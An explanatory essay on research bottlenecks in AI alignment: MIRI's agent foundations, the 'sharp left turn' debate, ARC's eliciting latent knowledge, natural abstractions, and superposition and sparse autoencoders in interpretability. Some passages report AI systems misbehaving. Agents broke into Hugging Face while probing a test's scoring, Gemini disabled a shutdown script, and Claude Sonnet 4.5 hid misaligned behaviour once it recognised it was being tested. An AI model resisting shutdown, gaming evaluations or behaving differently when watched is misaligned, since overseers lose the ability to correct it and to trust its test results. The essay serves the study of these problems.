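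### Making diamond with unlimited computing power

In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Soares explained that MIRI looked for problems that people could not solve even if the challenge were far simpler. He imagined programming a computer the size of Jupiter to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. The programmer would not have to settle any moral questions, and diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms that each bond to four others. Yet Soares argued that nobody could write the program, even a hopelessly slow version.

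People do know how to write slow programs for many other tasks. Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures with questions about them and scores the answers. A program could treat every computer program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discard those that disagree with the box's behavior so far, and give the answers that the remaining ones predict will score best. It only has to read off a predicted score, so it works without identifying what the hypotheses represent.

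If people built a device that measured diamond and gave a program a score, the program's best-scoring plan would probably be to break into the device and change the score. To pursue diamond rather than the score, the program would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and keep track of them as the model changed. A program that starts with atoms as its smallest objects may later discover protons, neutrons and electrons, and its new model might not label anything "carbon".

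Soares concluded that people knew how to solve some open problems in AI in principle and needed a faster method, but could not solve others even in principle. He put most of deep learning in the first group, and MIRI worked on the second. The success of deep learning since 2015 doesn't refute him, because he expected progress on the first group.

Soares's historical example was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and chess moves do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a program could play perfectly by searching every possible continuation. No computer could finish that search, but the idea underlies the programs that beat the world champion more than four decades later. Soares inferred that someone who can't describe even an impractically slow solution is probably missing a concept.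 Steam power is a partial counterexample, since engines improved for more than a century before anyone had the theory.

Soares also gave a reason to distrust testing. In 2002, the researchers Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that produces a regular oscillation. One of the winning circuits used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer instead of generating its own oscillation. The researchers would not have foreseen this if they had tested their designs on a simulated board without radio waves.

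Soares and Fallenstein, in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), had already listed the main gaps:

- **World models:** how a system can represent a world that contains the system itself.
- **Decision theory:** what it should count as the result of an action, for example when another agent has predicted the action.
- **Logical uncertainty:** how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't had time to work out.
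- **Vingean reflection:** how it can trust a successor that is smarter than it is, and whose actions it can't predict in detail.

MIRI later grouped these questions under the name "embedded agency". Standard theories treat an agent like someone playing a video game, who is outside the game's world and sees it through a screen. A real AI is a physical part of the world it reasons about, and is much smaller than that world.

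Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, defended this kind of research in 2018 with a dialogue set in a world that has aircraft but no theory of gravity. *The Plan* quotes part of it. Alfonso suggests pointing a spaceplane at the Moon and letting the pilot adjust. Beth replies that the right path may not involve pointing the nose at the Moon at all, and that everyone is still confused about how rockets move. The dialogue explains well why someone might study idealised problems first, but it is not evidence that alignment is like rocketry. Readers already know that Beth's world lacks a theory of gravity, while people disagree about whether alignment lacks anything comparable.

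MIRI's best-known result addresses logical uncertainty. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published an algorithm called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. They treated each probability as the price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. They proved that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits against these prices while risking only a limited amount. If no fast method can predict a distant digit of π better than chance, the price of "this digit is 7" has to settle near ten cents until the algorithm has time to compute the digit. Like Shannon's perfect chess player, logical induction is far too slow to use. Shannon's design led to practical chess programs, but logical induction has so far had no evident influence on how developers train AI.

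Outsiders found it hard to see why developers needed such results. In 2017 staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded MIRI, reported spending more than a hundred hours trying to write out the case in detail. Their versions didn't persuade them and didn't seem to capture MIRI's views either. MIRI had shown that some questions about ideal agents were open, but not that every safe AI depends on the answers. Language models have since made part of the diamond problem look different, because they have a usable concept of diamond without a programmer having specified where to store it. But nobody knows how to make a very capable system pursue that concept reliably.

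MIRI's leaders became discouraged for a different reason. They concluded that the work would take too long, not that the missing concepts were unnecessary. In 2020 MIRI announced that it was moving away from newer research directions, begun in 2017, because they had made too little progress. Soares wrote in 2022 that at the past decade's pace he would expect research on these basic confusions to take "a century" to produce enough understanding to align minds. In 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication first and parted with its agent foundations team.

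### Abilities that outrun alignment

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argued that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. He expects that at some point an AI will become able to master fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, and that whatever had kept it well behaved will fail at about the same time. He calls this the "sharp left turn". It doesn't require an AI that rewrites itself, since humans overtook other animals without redesigning their own brains.

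His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants. The apes ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their environment these drives led to descendants. Once humans could reason about reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal. They kept the same drives and invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

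Soares argues that very different kinds of training teach AI systems the same skills, because accurate beliefs and good planning help with nearly every task. He sees no similar pressure toward one particular goal, since these skills are useful for almost any goal. He also argues that the new skills can undermine restrictions that developers added earlier. For example, a system that plans well will notice that it can't finish its task if somebody switches it off.

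He illustrates this with a fictional company that trains an AI to follow instructions in English, to accept shutdown in video games and to answer moral questions. Every test goes well until the AI's abilities leap ahead, and then the restrictions fail. Good test results today would therefore not count against his claim, which he admits is inconvenient. He says he could change his mind because of a technical understanding of intelligence, or an AI that passed certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn, but he could not say in advance what those thresholds are.

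A solution would either keep an AI aligned through the change or align it afterwards. Soares would consider it an enormous advance to build an AI that predictably kept making diamond. He still calls a solution "necessary but not sufficient", since the diamond maker might, for example, resist correction. In terms of the six statements that make up a full bottleneck claim, he asserts that every viable plan has to deal with this problem, but not that it is the only problem.

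In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Soares reviewed other people's proposals and argued that most of them avoid the problem.

| Proposal | Soares's objection |
|---|---|
| Train AI to be truthful, then ask it whether it is plotting anything | Nobody knows how to make truthfulness survive the change, and truth is harder to specify than diamond |
| Train a second system to report what the first one knows | The first system may invent concepts that the second can't follow |
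| Divide the work among many narrow AI services | Either the services are too weak to matter, or one of them is general enough to bring back the whole problem |
| Develop tools for reading a network's internal workings | Useful, but current research aims too low to solve this problem |
| Find the concepts that all minds share | A real attempt at the problem, but probably based on a false hypothesis |

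Most of these objections come from imaginary dialogues, and Soares warned that he might be misrepresenting people. Some of them said he had. One researcher replied that the system for reporting knowledge was never meant to handle a sharp left turn. A researcher who helped write the truthfulness proposal denied offering it as a way around the hard problems. Soares did not think the problem was extraordinarily difficult. He was pessimistic mostly because so few people were working on it.

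Christiano answered in the comments that the argument was too vague to engage with. He wanted Soares to describe a specific kind of reasoning that an AI might use, so that they could ask whether a given safety method would still work. His own group routinely did this with cases such as an AI that draws long chains of logical conclusions, or one that keeps learning by trial and error after its release. These cases raised real problems, but he saw none that was both fatal and specific to a sharp left turn. He also thought that existing plans fail for more basic reasons, and therefore that nobody had found the sharp left turn by looking for a pattern in failed plans.

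Wentworth objected that stating a problem concretely can be the hardest part, in which case a researcher who works only on problems that are already concrete will never reach the important one. Wentworth added that Christiano's method would overlook dangers nobody had thought of. Christiano compared this objection to telling a cryptographer not to fix a known weakness because the real difficulty is that security is hard, though he admitted the comparison was unfair. He also said he was asking only for examples, not formal definitions. This seems fair to ask of anyone who wants other people to change their plans. Muller's question about gene copying was informal too, but he described the missing property well enough for readers to recognise an answer thirty years later. Soares offered one historical example and a threshold he hoped to recognise when he saw it.

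Other readers disputed the historical example of human evolution. They argued that evolution shaped the brain's systems of reward and learning, but each person's values develop through experience, so an AI in training is more like a growing child than an evolving species. Developers also choose what an AI learns from, which evolution could not do. Human behaviour has also generalised fairly well if it is compared with how people's ancestors behaved rather than with what selection favoured, since modern people still make friends, share food and tell stories. These points weaken Soares's evidence, but they don't show that an AI's good behaviour will last.

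AI capabilities have spread to many new fields since 2022, and failures have so far grown along with them rather than arriving suddenly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Christiano has since written that going from such a model to one that would try to take over a government involves no conceptual surprise, because the second is a smarter system doing the same kind of thing. If so, the outcome Soares fears could happen without a sharp left turn. Soares could reply that the turn is still ahead, and nothing so far rules this out.

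### Getting an AI to report what it knows

Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Its *Eliciting latent knowledge*, published that December, starts with an AI that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions. Developers could use it to choose the actions that lead to the best-looking video. But some actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. To predict that video correctly, the AI may have to recognize the tampering. ARC asked how to train the AI to tell people about such things, a problem known as ELK.

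In the standard example, the cameras watch a diamond in a vault. Developers add a reporter, a component that reads the AI's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would answer every training question correctly. The direct translator translates the AI's conclusion about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

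| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera | The diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

Training on the first two rows can't distinguish between the reporters, because both give the same answers there. Adding the third row to the training data makes things worse if the people who label it are also fooled, because they will mark "yes" as correct and training will favour the simulator. More cameras help only up to a point, since the reporter can learn to simulate a person who has more cameras.

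Training might favour the simulator even without such mistakes. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the AI and the human as having different networks of causes and effects. The direct translator needs a mapping between the two, which nobody knows how to build. The simulator only has to translate the observations, and then uses the human's own network to guess the rest. If that is the simpler task, training that favours simple solutions will usually find the simulator first. ARC considered the mapping between world models the core difficulty, and noted that it closely resembles the older problem of finding the carbon atoms in a model whose physics keeps changing.

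ARC judged each proposed training method by whether someone could describe a possible AI for which it would fail. In early 2022 ARC offered prizes for proposals and received 197. Several of those discussed in ARC's *ELK prize results* relied on the direct translator having more information than a simulator, which can only give a best guess from the video. The direct translator's answers should therefore vary more, so developers could reward reporters whose answers vary. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the AI's internal state as a source of randomness to pick one of the stories that fit the video. Its answers vary just as much but contain no extra knowledge.

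Real networks may be easier to deal with than the worst case. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested models that had learned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity could usually recover the right answer even then. By one measure, it closed 89 percent of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 percent on questions harder than those it had learned from. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew all the right answers, whereas ARC worried mainly about knowledge that people do not have and might struggle even to express. The models had also learned the correct facts before they learned to misreport them.

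*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) proves that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback during training is perfect. The vault example makes this result plausible, because two reporters that give the same answers in training look identical to anyone who sees only the answers. The theorem does not rule out a method that usually works, or one that examines the network's internal workings.

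### Explaining a network instead of sampling it

ARC has chosen to examine the internal workings of trained networks. Christiano, who had left for a government post, returned to run ARC in August 2026, and *Returning to ARC* sets out two bets. He thinks it very likely that every surprising result of a computation has an explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the surprising behaviour. If both bets are right, a computer search could find an explanation for a trained network's behaviour, which developers could use to predict when its good behaviour will stop.

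A problem from number theory shows what ARC means by an explanation. Each number below 2³⁰, about a billion, gets a score of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Someone who wants the average score checks 1,000 numbers and finds that 520 score +1 and 480 score −1, for a total of +40.

| Method | Assumption about the unchecked numbers | Estimated average |
|---|---|---|
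| Sampling | They resemble the checked ones | 40 ÷ 1,000 = 0.04 |
| Mechanistic | Nothing makes either score more common, so they cancel out | 40 ÷ 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00000004 |

The true average is very close to zero, so the mechanistic estimate is better here. It would be worse if some unnoticed pattern favoured even numbers, but ARC hopes that someone could then find the pattern and correct the estimate. The difference matters for AI because training selects networks that look good on the cases people check. An AI that behaves well in every test may still fail disastrously in a rare situation, and a method that relies on unseen behaviour resembling seen behaviour can't detect this.

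In 2026, a researcher at ARC described its progress. ARC conjectures that, for any design of network with random weights, some mechanistic method can estimate average behaviour at least as efficiently as sampling. It has an algorithm that does this for one simple design by calculating statistics layer by layer, and it has launched a public contest to improve such methods. But trained networks do not have random weights, and everything interesting about them comes from the structure that training adds. ARC needs to detect that structure and use it in the estimate. It does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of this step, and the researcher wrote that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

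The original question now gets less attention. The idea closest to it is a method for detecting when an AI's output looks good for the wrong reasons. According to the same researcher, nobody has turned that idea into a precise conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold. Christiano now thinks the "fundamental bottleneck" is finding explanations at all, so five years of work on one named barrier have led to another that seems to need solving first.

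Christiano makes a modest claim for ARC's research. *Returning to ARC* gives a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI. He thinks ARC has about a 10 percent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time, and that its work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20 percent to 19.6 percent. He calls ARC's approach the most promising single backup if other routes to safe AI fail, and does not say that every route depends on solving ARC's problem. He also makes a prediction that is easier to check than those of most people who name a barrier, which is that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

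### Concepts that every mind would use

Wentworth identified his bottleneck by asking where different plans get stuck. One plan in *The Plan* is to find an AI's internal concepts, choose a good goal among them and redirect the AI towards it. Researchers usually start by assuming that some convenient unit of the network, such as a single neuron, stands for one concept, and then find that it responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks they should have discovered what the right units are instead of choosing them in advance.

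Research on embedded agency looks quite different but runs into a similar question. Suppose someone wants a mathematical test that identifies anything in a simulated world that copies itself, as a bacterium does. No copy matches the original atom for atom, so most of the work is defining what has to stay the same. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth describes a related gap in biology. Biologists say that a bacterium tracks the sugar around it and swims towards more, but their equations describe only chemicals attaching and detaching. They have no general method for deriving the goal from the equations.

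Wentworth wants a definition of a shared concept that still works when a clever system searches for exceptions, as the definition of information does. Suppose a secret signal x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a device leaks y = x². The correlation between x and y is zero, so an engineer who checks only correlation will think the secret is safe. But anyone who sees y = 0 knows that x = 0. Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, is about 0.92 bits here, so checking it would expose the leak. When mutual information is zero, nobody can learn anything about x from y, however clever they are.

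He also pointed out in 2022 that he, Christiano and Garrabrant had converged on roughly the same problem from different directions, which is some of the best evidence for his claim. Soares had also pursued a similar idea on his own at MIRI. But these researchers had read and argued with one another for years. The convergence is also less impressive now than it was in 2022, because ARC has turned to explanations.

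Wentworth's simplest example of a natural abstraction, a concept that very different minds would all find useful, comes from a box of gas. Every collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion. After a short time, an observer who started with even a tiny uncertainty can predict what the gas will do only from its total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. This is as true for a superintelligence as for a person, so both would need the concept of energy or something equivalent.

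From 2023 he and David Lorell developed a more general idea, the natural latent. It is a summary of what the parts of a system have in common, and with two parts it has to meet two conditions:

1. Once someone knows the summary, neither part reveals anything more about the other.
2. Someone who sees either part alone can work out the summary.

The bias of a coin comes close. Suppose somebody flips the coin 2,000 times and splits the results into two halves. Anyone who knows the bias learns nothing about one half from the other, and either half alone is enough to estimate the bias to within about three percentage points.

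This helps with translation because, if an AI's summary meets the first condition and a person's summary meets the second, the AI's summary determines the person's. Once the AI's summary is fixed, the two parts are independent, so anything that can be worked out from each part separately can no longer vary. The person's summary can be worked out that way, so the AI's summary determines it, and the person's concept is present somewhere in the AI's. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the conclusion. But the argument assumes that the AI and the person agree on what the parts are and on how likely each observation is. An AI that understood the world much better than people do would disagree with them about probabilities, and ARC worried most about that case.

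In his 2025 update, Wentworth said natural latents were arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, and listed what they leave open:

- They show what information has to pass between parts of a system, but not how a mind should represent it.
- They may show which variables belong in a high-level law, such as the gas law, but not what the law is.
- They don't explain how to get from a summary back to realistic small-scale detail.
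- Engineers and scientists constantly draw systems as boxes joined by lines, and nobody has proved when such a drawing is enough.

Researchers know even less about how a network comes to represent the structure of its surroundings. Wentworth called this question "wide open", and his main task had become finding the next way to make progress.

Soares shared the hope behind this research, but he studied the earlier mathematics closely and was unimpressed. One theorem was meant to show which information survives at a distance, but it held only for infinitely many variables. Soares wanted to apply it to ordinary concepts such as windows, of which there are only finitely many. He already knew how to find abstractions like energy in perfectly behaved systems, and the hard part was relaxing those conditions. Natural latents address part of this criticism, since they work with as few as two variables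 and allow for approximation.

Soares also found a mistake in Wentworth's argument that markets are better models of intelligence than single agents are. Wentworth had based this partly on the fact that a market can refuse a sure gain. If a deal would cost Alice $1 and earn Bob $3, the market refuses it because Alice does, and it refuses the reverse deal because Bob does, even though the two deals together would leave each of them $2 richer. Soares pointed out that sufficiently capable traders would accept both deals and even out the gains between themselves, and Wentworth seems to have agreed.

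A commenter on the 2025 update thought Wentworth was jumping from a few examples straight to the most general principles, a mistake Francis Bacon had accused Aristotle's followers of making. The commenter also thought that natural latents lump together things that differ in important ways, such as one particular rigid object and the whole category "tree". Their remedy was to study many particular concepts in detail and generalise slowly. They also doubted that concepts such as love and humour, which may depend on how human minds work, would be natural for an AI. If they are not, a complete theory of natural abstraction could still leave out much of what people want an AI to care about.

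Wentworth's own tests suggest that the commenter has a point. In 2022 he reported that theory had advanced faster than he expected and practice more slowly. He and a colleague had each tried to calculate the natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulation in which cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules, and it "basically did not work". The Game of Life is a fair test because people who watch it soon name recurring shapes, such as "gliders" and "blinkers", and a general theory of abstraction should be able to find them too. A more limited version of the calculation worked quite well on a network that generates images.

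## Superposition as a named barrier in interpretability, 2022 to 2026

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Wentworth complained that researchers in this field choose their units of analysis in advance, and the obvious first choice is the single neuron. In 2022 a group at Anthropic proposed that neurons make poor units because of a problem they called superposition, and described what solving it would make possible. Researchers then built a tool to solve it, and by 2025 others had compared that tool with much simpler methods.

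### Five features in two dimensions

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. In Inception v1, an image-recognition network, one neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Someone who sees that this neuron is active learns very little about what the network is doing.

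In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied one possible explanation for polysemantic neurons. They assumed that a network represents features, meaning properties of its input such as "this text is in French", as directions in the space of its neurons' activity. A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network could therefore store far more features than it has neurons, if it can tolerate some interference between them. This is the superposition hypothesis. If it is true, each neuron takes part in many features and will look polysemantic.

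Elhage and colleagues tested whether training produces such arrangements by training a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

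Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72° apart. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction, so each neighbour of an active feature gets a false reading of cos 72°, or about 0.31. The two features farther away get cos 144°, about −0.81. The network can then subtract 0.31 from every reading and turn whatever is negative into zero:

| Active features | Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
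|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1 | Before | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Only 1 | After | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | Before | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | After | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature that is active alone comes through cleanly but weakened, which the network can correct with longer arrows. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, they look like a weak version of feature 2. If each feature is active 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active at once on only about 8 percent of inputs, so storing three extra features is worth the occasional mistake.

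Superposition occurs in at least some networks. Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy model, although the model fits several observations about larger networks. For example, Inception v1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, which detect rarer things.

### What a solution would provide

Elhage and colleagues wanted to show that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They thought the best way was to list every feature in the network, because a complete list would also cover dangers that nobody had thought to look for. They wrote that superposition is "a clear challenge to the most promising path we see". They defined a solution as any method that lets people list all the features, and argued that tracing how a network's weights carry out a computation generally depends on such a method too. Olah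 (2023) wrote in *Interpretability Dreams* that the group's research focused on solving this challenge as a foundation for everything else it hoped to do.

This bottleneck claim is about one research program, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks, and not all of alignment. It is more concrete than most claims in alignment because it includes a description of what a solution would let people do. Its weak point is the word "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and were not confident in any of them. They mostly defined a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, and they admitted that this definition was slightly circular.

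They saw two main ways out, besides combinations of the two. Researchers could train networks that have no superposition, or take an ordinary network and work out its feature directions afterwards. Bricken and colleagues tried the first by forcing neurons to be active very rarely, in some cases only one at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. A simple calculation explains why. Suppose a text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, each of which is followed by a different word, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off:

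| The neuron is on for | What the network still has to guess | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| A only | Nothing after A, otherwise one word out of three | ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | Always one word out of two | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

Training favours the neuron that responds to two unrelated things because it gives a lower loss. Superposition is therefore not the only cause of the unreadable neurons it was meant to explain, and removing it would not be enough to make neurons readable.

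### Sparse autoencoders

That left the search for feature directions in ordinary networks. The main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite the activity of the first as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If x is the list of neuron activities, an SAE works like this:

```
Strength of each feature:   f  = ReLU(W(x - b) + c)
Reconstruction:             x' = b + f1*d1 + f2*d2 + ...
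Loss:                       |x - x'|^2 + λ(f1 + f2 + ...)
```

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and d1, d2 and so on are the feature directions. Training adjusts these directions along with W, b and c. The first part of the loss penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises using many features, and the number λ sets the strength of this penalty.

In the pentagon, a point 0.62 of the way along feature 2's direction could come from feature 2 alone, at a strength of 0.62, or from features 1 and 3 together, both at full strength. Features 1 and 3 would have a total strength of 2, so the second part leads the SAE to use feature 2 alone. That is usually right if features are rarely active together, but it is wrong whenever features 1 and 3 were both present.

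Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, using eight billion samples of its activity. The dictionary they studied most had 4,096 features, with separate ones for such things as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A rater who didn't know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret. Artificially switching on a feature also changed the model's output in predictable ways. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, which announced the results, described the next main obstacle as "engineering rather than science". So Anthropic thought the conceptual barrier might already have been overcome.

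Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) had independently developed the same approach in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. The engineering then advanced quickly. In May 2024 Anthropic published dictionaries of up to 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in commercial use. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when researchers amplified it enough, the model described itself as the bridge. A month later, OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activity at one point with the SAE's reconstruction, the model performed only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the dictionary had evidently left out information that mattered a great deal to performance.

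### A comparison with simple probes

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers could not check an SAE's dictionary against them. They mostly measured how accurately an SAE reconstructed the model's activity for a given number of active features. In 2025, after working on SAEs for much of 2024, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind decided to try them on a practical task instead. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to serve ambitious goals, they should already make possible something that was hard to do without them.

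The team compared two kinds of detector for harmful user requests, using Gemma 2, an open model with nine billion parameters. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the model's internal activity, with weights learned from labelled examples. An SAE probe does the same with one or a few of the SAE's features. The team expected SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

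They trained the detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply, and the test set used different jailbreaks from the training set. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

| Detector | On familiar kinds of prompt | On unfamiliar kinds |
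|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Score of 1.0 | Score of about 0.999 |
| SAE probe, one feature | Could not fit even the training examples | Worse than the linear probe |
| SAE probe, about 20 features | Almost perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

The score is the chance that a detector rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction. Compared with a probe trained on the original activity, it scored only 0.002 lower on familiar kinds of prompt but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so the SAE had discarded information that the detector needed.

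The linear probe was nearly perfect, so SAEs could at best have tied on this task. But the result still counts against them, because the team had made a definite prediction and found the opposite. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion after comparing the methods on many datasets. SAEs sometimes did better on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers said they had been "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared each time they found a stronger baseline.

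Neither comparison tested the main purpose of SAEs. Elhage and colleagues wanted to find dangers that nobody had thought of, whereas someone who trains a probe has to decide what to look for and supply labelled examples. SAEs did better at discovery. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and found that only the harmless examples contained questions. Correcting the data helped both kinds of detector. However, Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods, even for discovery.

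### Splitting and absorption

Researchers had meanwhile found that the penalty on feature strength makes an SAE underestimate every feature. If the true strength is 1, the SAE minimises (1 − f)² + λf, and the best f is 1 − λ/2, so a λ of 0.2 gives 0.9 instead of 1. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) largely removed this error by deciding which features are active separately from estimating how strong they are.

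Other faults, such as feature splitting, are harder to remove. A larger dictionary replaces one feature with several narrower ones, so the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary. Anthropic presented this in 2023 as a useful way to change the resolution, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a complete list of features, because there may be no correct number of entries.

Feature absorption is more misleading. Suppose a model represents "begins with S" and "the word *short*" as two directions at right angles. Both are present whenever the word is "short", so representing them separately takes two features with a total strength of 2. An SAE can reconstruct the same activity with a strength of √2, or about 1.41, by learning a single direction that combines them. The "begins with S" feature then doesn't activate on "short" but works normally on most other words. Someone who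 used it as a detector would miss exceptions that they couldn't predict from its description. A missed case might be the dangerous one, so absorption could seriously undermine a safety argument.

The dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls stability a bare minimum for high-stakes uses and says that the same SAE, trained twice on the same data, may find different concepts. In a 2025 comparison, two large dictionaries for the same part of a Llama model shared only about 30 percent of their features. Bricken and colleagues had found many similar features even in different models, so some features are evidently robust, but researchers can't assume that any particular feature is.

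### A poor tool, a wrong unit or the wrong goal

One response to these results is that SAEs are poor tools for a sound purpose. Some evidence supports this. Larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones had left in the error, and Smith and colleagues thought that the Matryoshka SAE, which makes a fairly small change to the loss, had substantially reduced absorption. A survey, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), finds that SAEs' reported usefulness depends on how researchers set up the task, and that many studies still lack comparisons under matched conditions. It also distinguishes whether a feature makes sense to a reader from whether the network computes with it, since people often confuse the two.

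A deeper worry is that networks may not be made of features at all. Smith and colleagues doubted that a single set of "true concepts" exists inside a model, and Bricken and colleagues had left open whether features were only a convenient description. Some concepts are not single directions. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use that circle for calculations such as "two days after Monday". A dictionary of separate directions can describe points on a circle, but it does not show that they form one. Similarly, in the microprocessor study, listing what each transistor responded to did not reveal how the chip worked. If this worry is right, part of the superposition problem as first posed will disappear, because the features that superposition was supposed to hide never existed in that form.

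Others decided that the goal itself was mistaken. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, had been one of the best-known advocates of reverse-engineering networks. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in 2025, summarised his new view by saying that the most ambitious version of the field was "probably dead". Nanda said he had become "a big convert to probes".

### The pragmatic turn

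Nanda and his team set out their new approach in December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which still listed superposition among several reasons why nearly complete reverse-engineering was out of reach. SAEs also leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, which obscures what the first part did. Models now write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so much of their computation no longer happens in a single pass through the network. Solving superposition would not remove these last two problems.

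The team now starts with a goal that matters for safety, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. When Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the team read its written reasoning rather than examining its internal activity. The reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused the model. When the team told it clearly that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

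The main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. Researchers compared its internal activity on two contrasting prompts, took the difference as the direction for "this is a test", and subtracted it. Misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8 percent of the time. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better than this single subtraction. The researchers concede that the direction might also have contained something that caused bad behaviour, though they doubt it.

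The example shows that people can use a network's internal workings to improve a safety test without solving superposition. It does not show that they have bypassed the original problem, because the goal is different. Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for saying that a model contains no harmful mechanism of any kind, whereas Anthropic's researchers already knew which behaviour to look for. Nanda's team acknowledge that "in a strictly technical sense" they are suggesting that people give up on complete reverse-engineering, which they don't think is necessary to make AI safe.

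One critic, commenting on the post by Nanda's team, argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, and that demanding early results steers people away from such discoveries. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that interpretability research takes extra resources, so judging it only against less demanding methods favors work that outperforms them over work that produces understanding. The team partly accepts the commenter's point and thinks some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expects too many to do so anyway because that work is more appealing.

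### Circuits and parameters

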